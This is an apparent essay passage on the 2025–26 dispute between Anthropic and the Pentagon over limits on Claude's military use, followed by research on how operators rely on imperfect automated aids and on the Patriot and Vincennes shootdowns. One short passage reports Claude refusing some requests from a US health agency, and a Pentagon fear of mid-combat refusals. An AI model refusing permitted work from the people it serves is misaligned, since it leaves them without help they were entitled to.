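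In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to remove most of them but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

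Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In January he added that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and wasn't second-guessing how the Department ran its operations.

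Amodei made the same case publicly on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that frontier AI systems (the most advanced models) were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He defended the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but that the Department had not accepted. He also wanted oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

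Amodei gave no error rate in his statement, either for Claude at the time or for a weapon he would accept. The statement was also about large general-purpose models, so it does not show that a smaller program trained only to recognise tanks is unreliable. Missy Cummings, a former Navy combat pilot, welcomed Anthropic's stance but criticised the AI industry for overselling its technology, according to TechCentral.ie. She wants human oversight of every military use of AI.

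According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, one company official's chief concern was that Anthropic hadn't validated Claude for compiling lists of targets, a task that would still leave the decision to people. An untested model may turn out to be good at a task, but no one can say how far to trust it until someone tests it.

### What the Pentagon answered

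The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should determine how it uses AI. In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Department's AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. In terms of the cost rule for thresholds, Hegseth was claiming that delay would do more harm than the errors of an imperfect system, but he estimated neither.

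Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

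DW reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military didn't want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That makes it harder to see what the military would have lost by accepting Anthropic's limit. Michael gave two practical reasons for wanting the limit removed.

One was speed. According to SecurityWeek, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States only 90 seconds to respond. He thought an autonomous response would carry little risk because the interception would take place in space. This is a good argument for automating missile interception, but not for automating a drone that looks for fighters in a town, which a contract for all lawful uses might also cover.

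The two sides may not have disagreed much about missile defence anyway. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable to automating it. But a defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when Amodei was asked whether the military could use Claude against an incoming nuclear missile, he answered that it could call the company. Michael similarly claimed in a court declaration that the Department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to the company's limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

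His other reason was that Claude might fail by doing too little. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael told colleagues he feared that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight, leaving troops at risk. A missile defence that refuses to fire is also unreliable. The fear had some basis, because the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from a US health agency in 2025. But a contractual limit doesn't make a model refuse anything, so deleting it wouldn't have made refusals less likely. Tests might show how often Claude refuses, and the Department already tested each new Claude model before approving it.

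Critics saw a wider retreat from human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that Hegseth's memorandum had "apparently removed" a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum doesn't mention that requirement, but it does direct officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with its orders. The concern is therefore reasonable, though the text alone doesn't show that the requirement was removed.

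### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic did not give in. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal decision on March 3, yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

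The Department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the California court set aside the label imposed under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, under a broader 2018 law. That law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might mean well. But the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority thought the Department couldn't be expected to keep using an old one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the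 Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she didn't think Congress meant the law to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms.

The cases were about procurement and free speech. The judges did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, so neither side can cite the rulings as evidence on that question.

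On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to rehear the case. Going into December, therefore, only the label under the 2018 law remains in force, not the one under the older law.

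The Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the planned move in September, and Human Rights Watch notes that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" terms. Amodei's objection was about all frontier models, so changing suppliers doesn't answer it. If he was right in February, competitors' frontier models were also too unreliable then.

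### Whether "not yet" commits anyone to "eventually"

If unreliability were Anthropic's only objection, the company would have to accept a weapon that proved reliable enough. Amodei came close to saying so when he offered to help improve the technology. People who oppose machine killing on principle should therefore not count him as an ally, even though he refused contract terms they would also have refused. Arkin's support for a moratorium is also provisional.

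But Amodei also asked for oversight and guardrails. In a January essay he warned against democratic governments abusing AI, and discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that wanted to kill its opponents would find an accurate drone more useful than an inaccurate one. Someone with this fear can refuse a weapon that passes every accuracy test without contradicting himself, as long as he has said that accuracy was never his only condition. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which suggests that those limits didn't depend only on test results.

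A bigger problem with "not yet" is that nobody has to specify how reliable the weapon must become. Critics can ask for a little more reliability after every improvement, and a supplier that needs the contract can announce that its model is now good enough. Critics and suppliers could prevent both by agreeing in advance on the task, the conditions and the acceptable error rate. Evidence is also hard to get. Dresp-Langley (2023), in *The weaponization of artificial intelligence*, asserts that autonomous weapons fail the test of distinction, but observes that the military generally doesn't publish its research on them, so many people argue from common sense instead.

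When critics say that no autonomous weapon is reliable enough yet, defenders can reply that people may die during the wait, which is also their objection to a fixed standard. That argument holds only if the weapon would already make fewer mistakes than soldiers on the same task.

One officer in Lushenko's survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The remark was about trust and did not say that an army mustn't use such weapons. A commander may never fully trust a young lieutenant either, and still send him out on patrol with a radio and clear orders. If the officer meant that good test results can't guarantee good behaviour in battle, the caution may be well calibrated. If the officer would withhold full trust even from a weapon that had proved itself in battle many times, at some point the distrust would no longer match the weapon's reliability.

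## Whether people rely on a machine in proportion to its reliability

If a manufacturer raises its drone's accuracy from 80 to 95 percent, the army may expect operators to launch it more often. People who want a stated accuracy for autonomous weapons are assuming something like this, because the requirement does little good if operators ignore a drone that meets it. People who define reliability for a particular use and user expect reliance to depend on many other things too. The officers in Lushenko's survey reported more trust in more precise systems, but they were rating descriptions, not using the systems. Psychologists have also observed what people do when a machine they work with makes mistakes.

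### How psychologists measure reliance

Experimenters usually give a volunteer two jobs at once and a machine that helps with one of them. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for dangerous readings. Some students had an aid that alerted them when it detected a failure. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and half of the trials contained a real failure, a much higher share than most operators see in practice.

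The experimenters choose beforehand which alarms will be false and which failures the aid will miss, so they know its error rate exactly. They usually call the share of its answers that are right its "reliability", though "accuracy" is more precise. Volunteers report on a questionnaire how much they trust the aid. The experimenters also observe whether volunteers act on its alarms, which psychologists call compliance, and whether they relax while it is silent, which they call reliance in a narrow sense. Volunteers who don't trust the silence keep glancing at the gauge and steer worse than those who trust it and leave the gauge alone.

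In the University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) also distinguishes people who follow an aid blindly from people who first check its answer, for instance against a photo or video feed. Experimenters can't tell the two groups apart if they record only whether a volunteer agreed with the aid.

These experiments apply better to a drone that proposes targets than to one that attacks by itself. An operator whose drone attacks by itself has no alarm to act on. She relies on the drone by launching it and by doing other work while it flies.

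### The crossover at 70 percent

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of many such experiments to find out how unreliable an aid could be before people did better without it. Schuler counts 20 studies in their synthesis. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, count 16. Both report 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one.

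Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid helped by a statistically significant amount, −1 if it did significant harm, and 0 if the difference could be due to chance. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the experiment had tested several levels of accuracy and one was significantly better or worse than the next. They then fitted a straight line to the scores, which rose with accuracy. Accuracy explained 41 percent of the variation in scores, and the line crossed zero at 70 percent accuracy (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77 percent). Below 70 percent, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

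An army couldn't adopt 70 percent as the minimum reliability for an autonomous drone, because Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which the volunteers could see all the information the aid had. A volunteer who doubted an alarm could check the gauge, so people could catch some of the aid's errors. An operator who sends a drone over a road she can't see has nothing comparable to check, so nobody corrects the drone's errors before it fires.

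The crossover also depends on how accurate people are without the aid. Someone who classifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly by eye would do worse if she always followed an aid that was right 70 percent of the time. If fog cut her accuracy to 55 percent, following the same aid would help her. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested an aid that looked for military targets alongside people running a simulated drone. The targets were very hard to find, and an aid that was only 60 percent accurate still improved people's performance.

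In theory, even a poor aid needn't do any harm. Suppose that a person and an aid make their errors independently, that targets and non-targets are equally common, and that the aid reports how sure it is. If the person gives each opinion the weight it deserves, their joint sensitivity is

d′(team) = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)²]

A person who is right 75 percent of the time has a d′ of 1.35, and an aid that is right 70 percent of the time has a d′ of 1.05. Together they could reach 1.71, which corresponds to about 80 percent accuracy. If people with such an aid do no better than they would alone, part of the problem is how they use it. They may give its advice the wrong weight, or lose time and attention to its false alarms.

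People tend to use aids inefficiently. Bartlett and McCarley had volunteers judge whether images contained more orange or more blue dots, with help from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time, and compared the results with seven statistical models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. In a later experiment, which Schuler summarises, the two researchers tested aids that were between 60 and 96 percent accurate. The better aids improved people's judgements, but people wasted less of the help from the poorer ones. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people waste some of an aid's help because they move their own threshold toward its answer, but not far enough. If operators treat a drone's advice the same way, a more accurate drone will improve their decisions by less than it could.

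### What later analyses found

Rein and colleagues repeated the synthesis with a better measure. A significance score treats a huge benefit and a barely detectable one alike, so they used the size of each effect, in standard deviations. They kept nine of the earlier studies, dropped others that lacked a usable comparison with unaided people or enough detail, and added three. Their 34 comparisons gave this line:

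effect of the aid = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

It crosses zero at 65 percent, close to the older figure. But resampling the data a million times gave a 95 percent interval of 39 to 72 percent for the crossover. An aid that is 39 percent reliable would be less accurate than a coin toss where targets and non-targets are equally common.

Only two of the twelve studies found that an aid did any harm, and both came from one research group that used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, it would be impossible to calculate a crossover from harm to benefit. Aids of about the same accuracy also had very different effects, so the task evidently mattered at least as much as the small difference in accuracy. People running a simulated drone did up to 0.78 standard deviations worse with an aid that was 64 percent accurate, while people searching an artificial display did about three standard deviations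 better with one that was 67 percent accurate.

Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between an aid's precision and the benefit people got from it, although the studies were too few and too varied to rule one out. This makes it harder to use laboratory data to set a required precision for weapons.

The aviation agency wanted to know whether to show more air traffic controllers the warnings from Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. The answer depended on whether analysts gave the software credit for aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored. Its accuracy was above the whole range for the crossover if they counted a large number of those pairs, and below the range if they counted none. A drone's testers would face the same choice. They could bring its accuracy close to 100 percent, without improving the drone, by counting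 every bush and farmhouse it did not attack as a correct decision.

Schuler examined how often people follow an aid, regardless of whether following it helps them. The search found 20,485 separate records, of which 22 studies qualified. When an aid's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) rose by ten percentage points, the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose by about seven points. When the share of silences that were correct rose by ten points, the share that people accepted without checking rose by about nine. People also checked less as the aid improved.

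People obeyed alarms blindly more often than they checked them once precision, the share of alarms that were correct, reached about 70 percent. For silence, the crossover came at about 60 percent. Schuler notes that both figures are close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover and takes this as a sign that people check when they should. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the figures for checking come from only three articles on alarms and two on silence, and Wickens and Dixon measured overall accuracy rather than precision.

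### Why proportionate reliance can be a mistake

On average, people's reliance on an aid rises roughly in a straight line with its accuracy, but individuals often behave differently. Schuler describes experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant with aids whose precision ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When they could not check an alarm, most volunteers either obeyed at least nine in ten alarms or ignored at least nine in ten. Only aids with a precision of 50 percent or less led anyone to ignore nearly all alarms. The average can therefore rise smoothly simply because more people switch from ignoring the aid to obeying it.

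Switching can also be the better strategy. Suppose 70 percent of alarms are true, the operator can't check them, and acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one. If she acts on every alarm, she is right 70 percent of the time. If she acts on a random 70 percent of them, she is right only 58 percent of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Some people do act on alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching.

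The cost rule for thresholds leads to the same conclusion. An officer who wants 95 percent certainty before a strike should reject both a proposal with a 70 percent chance of being right and one with a 90 percent chance, even though she has good reason to trust the second more. Her trust should rise gradually with the weapon's precision, but she should never let it strike below 95 percent and always let it strike at or above that. This supports those who want a stated minimum, although the right minimum depends on the harm each error would do.

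Manzey's volunteers ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them, but went back to ignoring alarms when the experimenters made their other task harder. A soldier who checks every strike proposed by a drone while working in a quiet control room may therefore stop checking in battle, even if the drone's error rate stays the same.

### False alarms and misses

Dixon and colleagues compared two aids that were both right in 60 percent of trials. Over 80 trials, each made 32 errors, which were all false alarms for one aid and all missed failures for the other.

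Students whose aid missed failures learned to watch the gauge. They acted on every true alarm and found 95 percent of the failures the aid had missed. Students whose aid gave false alarms acted on 93 percent of the true alarms but also on 35 percent of the false ones. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than both the other group and students with no aid.

They also steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded. They could have avoided this by ignoring the gauge whenever the aid was silent, because it never missed a failure. The false alarms seem to have made them doubt the aid in general, including its silence, which was perfectly reliable.

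In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to see where such losses come from. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for small camouflaged objects on the way and watched the drone's gauges for failures. An automated aid helped only with the gauges. With ten real failures to detect, each imperfect version of the aid made four errors, either three false alarms and a miss or three misses and a false alarm.

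| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time in busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Every group found every failure in quiet periods, but in busy ones pilots with either imperfect aid did much worse than pilots with no aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with about four seconds for those with the perfect aid or the miss-prone one, and then spent several more seconds making sure the alarm was real. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges immediately when it gave an alarm, but in quiet periods they watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid did. The groups were small, so the exact percentages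 could easily change in another experiment.

Other studies suggest that misses do more damage. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a collision warning that was right 75 percent of the time. When they lowered its threshold so that it made four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each, pilots became more accurate and flew better. In another chemical plant simulation that Schuler describes, people obeyed about a quarter fewer alarms without checking when the share of correct alarms fell from 90 to 70 percent. Their willingness to trust silence without checking fell by the same amount when the share of the time that silence was correct fell from 98 to 93 percent.

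The share of alarms that were false may explain part of the conflict. Alarms were right 72 percent of the time for Wickens and Colcombe's pilots and 56 percent of the time for Dixon's students. People may put up with false alarms until they become almost as common as true ones. On the drone's road with one target in a hundred, five out of six alarms would be false, a much higher share than these volunteers faced.

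It also matters whether the operator or the drone acts on an alarm. If the operator must approve each strike, she can refuse when the drone mistakes an ambulance for a target, and she loses only some time and some faith in the machine. If the drone attacks by itself, she learns of the false alarm after people have died. She may also never hear about the tanks it misses, and so may overrate a drone that misses many.

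### Telling friend from enemy

Identifying friends and enemies is closer to a weapon's work than watching gauges is. Engineers have designed aids that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal at a possible target. If a signal comes back, the soldier takes it as proof that the target is a friend. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* explains that such aids should reduce deaths from friendly fire if gunners rely on them appropriately, but that people had both overused and underused earlier automated systems.

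An identification aid deserves more trust when it receives a return signal than when it receives none. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, which Schuler describes, as do Rein and colleagues, the aid was always right when it identified a friend. When it answered "unknown", the target could be an enemy, a neutral or a friend. One version of the aid had a precision of 67 percent and an overall accuracy of 75 percent, and a better version reached 80 and 88 percent. Students performed about 1.6 standard deviations better with the more accurate version than with no aid. The improvement with the less accurate version was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

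The experimenters also told some of the students how often the aid's warnings were right, and those students relied on it more appropriately than students who had to find out for themselves. A manufacturer could help operators in the same way by publishing its drone's precision for a particular kind of road.

Publishing a general accuracy figure may have less effect. In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, summarised by Schuler, people managed a simulated warehouse over two or four days with an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The experimenters told some of them that the aid was more accurate than that and others that it was less accurate, but this made no difference to how often people followed it. The volunteers had plenty of chances to see the aid's errors, and their own experience seems to have outweighed what they were told.

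That experience takes time to change how much people rely on a machine, and a drop in reliability changes it more than a rise. In two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues, also in Schuler's review, volunteers classified vessels in a maritime simulation with an automated aid. At first they used the aid too little, and they were slow to adjust. When its accuracy rose from 55 to 95 percent partway through, they gradually used it more. When its accuracy fell from 95 to 55 percent, their use changed by a larger amount. After an army fixes a bad fault in its drone, operators may therefore keep avoiding it for some time, and they would be right to wait for some evidence that the repair had worked.

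### Robots that explain their mistakes

In the simulations with the robotic mule, people trusted the robot less after its errors, whatever it displayed. This gave little support to the idea that a drone could soften the effect of its errors by explaining itself. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes how participants watched a team of soldiers and a robot move along a course. The soldiers always responded correctly to what they met, but the robot sometimes misunderstood and did the wrong thing.

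The robot always gave the reasons for its actions and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions. The experiment therefore compared more explanation with less, and can't show the effect of giving none. The participants also only watched the robot. An explanation might be more useful to an operator who could use it to stop the next strike. The Israeli personnel, who followed recommendations more often when they were explained, could do this.

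### Soldiers with armed robots

When the US Army tried out armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers gave them low trust ratings even though most crews shot well with them. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) followed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, through live gunnery. Three crews reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in at least six of their seven engagements. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicle's trustworthiness at 1.57 on average and gunners at 3.50, both below the neutral score of 4. Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after a lot of training.

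This could be undertrust or good judgement. The vehicles were at an early stage of development, their displays had technical faults, and safety rules limited how fast they could drive by themselves. The good gunnery scores measured the whole crew's performance and showed little about the vehicles' autonomous functions. The soldiers often chose not to use those functions, so they had few chances to learn how reliable the functions were.

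The gunners also rated the vehicle's self-driving poorly, although driving wasn't their job and they hadn't used that function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators had influenced the gunners. If trust spreads this way, a drone's reputation in a unit may depend heavily on what happened to the first person who flew it.

### The experiment nobody has completed

The US Army has come close to running a proper experiment on weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on six events at which 114 soldiers discussed, watched or used lethal drones, armed four-legged robots and related systems. At one event, 18 soldiers used a drone to drop training rounds on stationary targets. The researchers divided them into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees, a comparison laboratory psychologists have often made with gauges and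 dots. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. A four-legged robot with live ammunition also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it could adjust the gun's aim and finish a round of practice.

Those breakdowns probably taught the soldiers something about reliability, but they don't show how trust varies with a targeting error rate. Trust was also difficult to measure. Existing questionnaires draw mostly on civilians or on young personnel with little field experience, so the team wrote its own, which asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy". The questions didn't group together in the analysis as questions about trust should, and the researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly. They were still analysing their data when they published.

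Konaev and colleagues noted in 2021 that research on trust deals mostly with automation and older expert systems, and much less with autonomous ones. An experiment to fill this gap would randomly assign trained operators to drones with different rates of false alarms and misses, and let them work with the drones for weeks. The drones would choose their own targets and mark them with a harmless laser or a training round. The researchers would give out questionnaires and record how often each operator launched her drone, over what terrain, and how closely she watched it. Some operators would see mostly real targets and others hardly any, because an aid's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) seems to influence people at least as much as its accuracy. One group would do the same job without a drone, so the researchers could tell whether those who relied on the machine were right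 to do so.

They would also have to test much more accurate machines than most psychologists have. The best aid in Rein and colleagues' data was right 98 percent of the time, and many were right less than 80 percent of the time. At the false-alarm rate the imaginary drone needed, one in 2,000, an operator who watched it assess 300 harmless vehicles would have an 86 percent chance of seeing no false alarms. With a drone ten times better, the chance would be 98.5 percent. Most operators couldn't tell the two drones apart from experience, so the slow trial and error that laboratory volunteers learn by would hardly help them, and they would have to rely on other people's tests for the false-alarm rate.

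## Whether the human teammate catches the machine's errors

An army might accept a drone that is wrong about one vehicle in 20 if an operator has to approve every strike and refuses the wrong ones. The number of wrong strikes then depends on the operator as much as on the drone. If she approves nearly everything, the army has accepted a less reliable drone without gaining an effective check on its errors.

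### West Point cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how well future officers resist a machine's mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, all with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

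After five practice rounds, each person had ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, people answered, then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. A computer decided at random whether the advice was right. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

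| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians an estimated 18.2 percent.

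The figure of about 45 percent for rejecting correct advice is probably misleading. Since about half the advice was correct, this figure would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so they must often have had the right answer before the advice came. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, yet their totals are about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who already agreed with the AI, so it doesn't measure how many distrusted good advice.

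Advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the cadets' caution served them well. But an operator who ignored a drone that was right 95 percent of the time would be making a mistake. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they said it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Paying attention to testing is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

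Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, yet participants' AI background did not predict their errors once the analysis controlled for group. Practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI did not predict errors either.

The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, but Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying these aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and Michael Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

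The experiment is a poor model of an operator working with a drone for two reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator's screen may show the drone's proposal first. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to stop an attack because the drone gave no warning.

### A little knowledge of AI

The earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), covered 9,000 adults of all ages in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while more knowledge teaches them what can go wrong.

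These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because changing an answer can improve it. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background corrected an error in about half the changes they made on an algorithm's advice, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. That suggests knowledge of AI helps people decide when to take such advice, although it made no detectable difference in the West Point comparison.

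Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. An operator who can't tell a tank from a lorry by herself has little basis for overruling a drone's identification.

### How a better machine can make a worse team

Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrong. If the operator catches half of the errors, 25 wrong strikes go ahead. The manufacturer then improves the software so that only 40 proposals are wrong, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only a tenth of the errors. Now 36 wrong strikes go ahead. In general,

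wrong strikes = proposals × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

If the operator catches only a tenth of the errors, the manufacturer would have to cut them from 50 to about 28 to match the old team, which let 25 through. If the drone makes 40 errors, she would have to catch 15 of them, or 37.5 percent. Both drones are far above the 70 percent accuracy at which aids start to help on average, so a further improvement above that level isn't guaranteed to help.

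These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the effect they illustrate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was always high than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. People have little reason to keep checking an aid that has been right all day, but periods of poor accuracy remind them to check.

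Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two kinds of aid differed in steadiness as well as average accuracy. But Schuler's finding that people check less as an aid improves also suggests it. In the example, the loss of checking outweighs the gain in accuracy, but neither result shows that this is usually the case.

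The share of errors the operator catches could also fall even if she checks every proposal as carefully as before. Engineers are likely to fix the obvious mistakes first, and those that remain may be ones she would make too, such as taking a lorry for a tank.

A careful operator will also sometimes refuse a correct proposal. Suppose the operator of the old drone turns down 50 of its 950 correct proposals, while the trusting operator of the new one turns down 10 of 960. The team with the old drone makes 11 fewer wrong strikes but misses 40 more targets. It is the better team only if a wrong strike is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a missed target.

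### The Patriot crews

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The crews were supposed to catch the system's errors, but the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained them to trust the software.

They first hit a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the rules allowed the system's operators to fire in self-defence and that they had 60 seconds to decide.

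John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who helped investigate the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews then began keeping their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before it fired. They still shot down the US Navy F/A-18. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the tactical director either did not know or forgot that readying the launchers would release a shot. The interceptor's seeker then found the aircraft instead.

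An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The crews also had little to check the machine against. The Defense Science Board found that poor links between air defence systems could leave a battery "very much alone", and a crew that sees only the Patriot's own picture will find it hard to notice when that picture is wrong.

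In a paper he drafted in 1992, Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. He writes that the Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control and better training. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

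The general in charge of air defence training described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can stay alert under those conditions, and came to think that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a system reliably.

### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake, acting on a belief that their own system's data contradicted. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later they shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

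The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Early on, a sailor picked up a military identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the equipment didn't automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. From then on, key crew members were convinced they were tracking an F-14.

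As the plane came closer, another sailor reported that it was losing height and speeding towards the ship. The tapes show that it climbed steadily throughout. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have seen this on his console, but he passed the report on without looking, later explaining, "I reacted to people".

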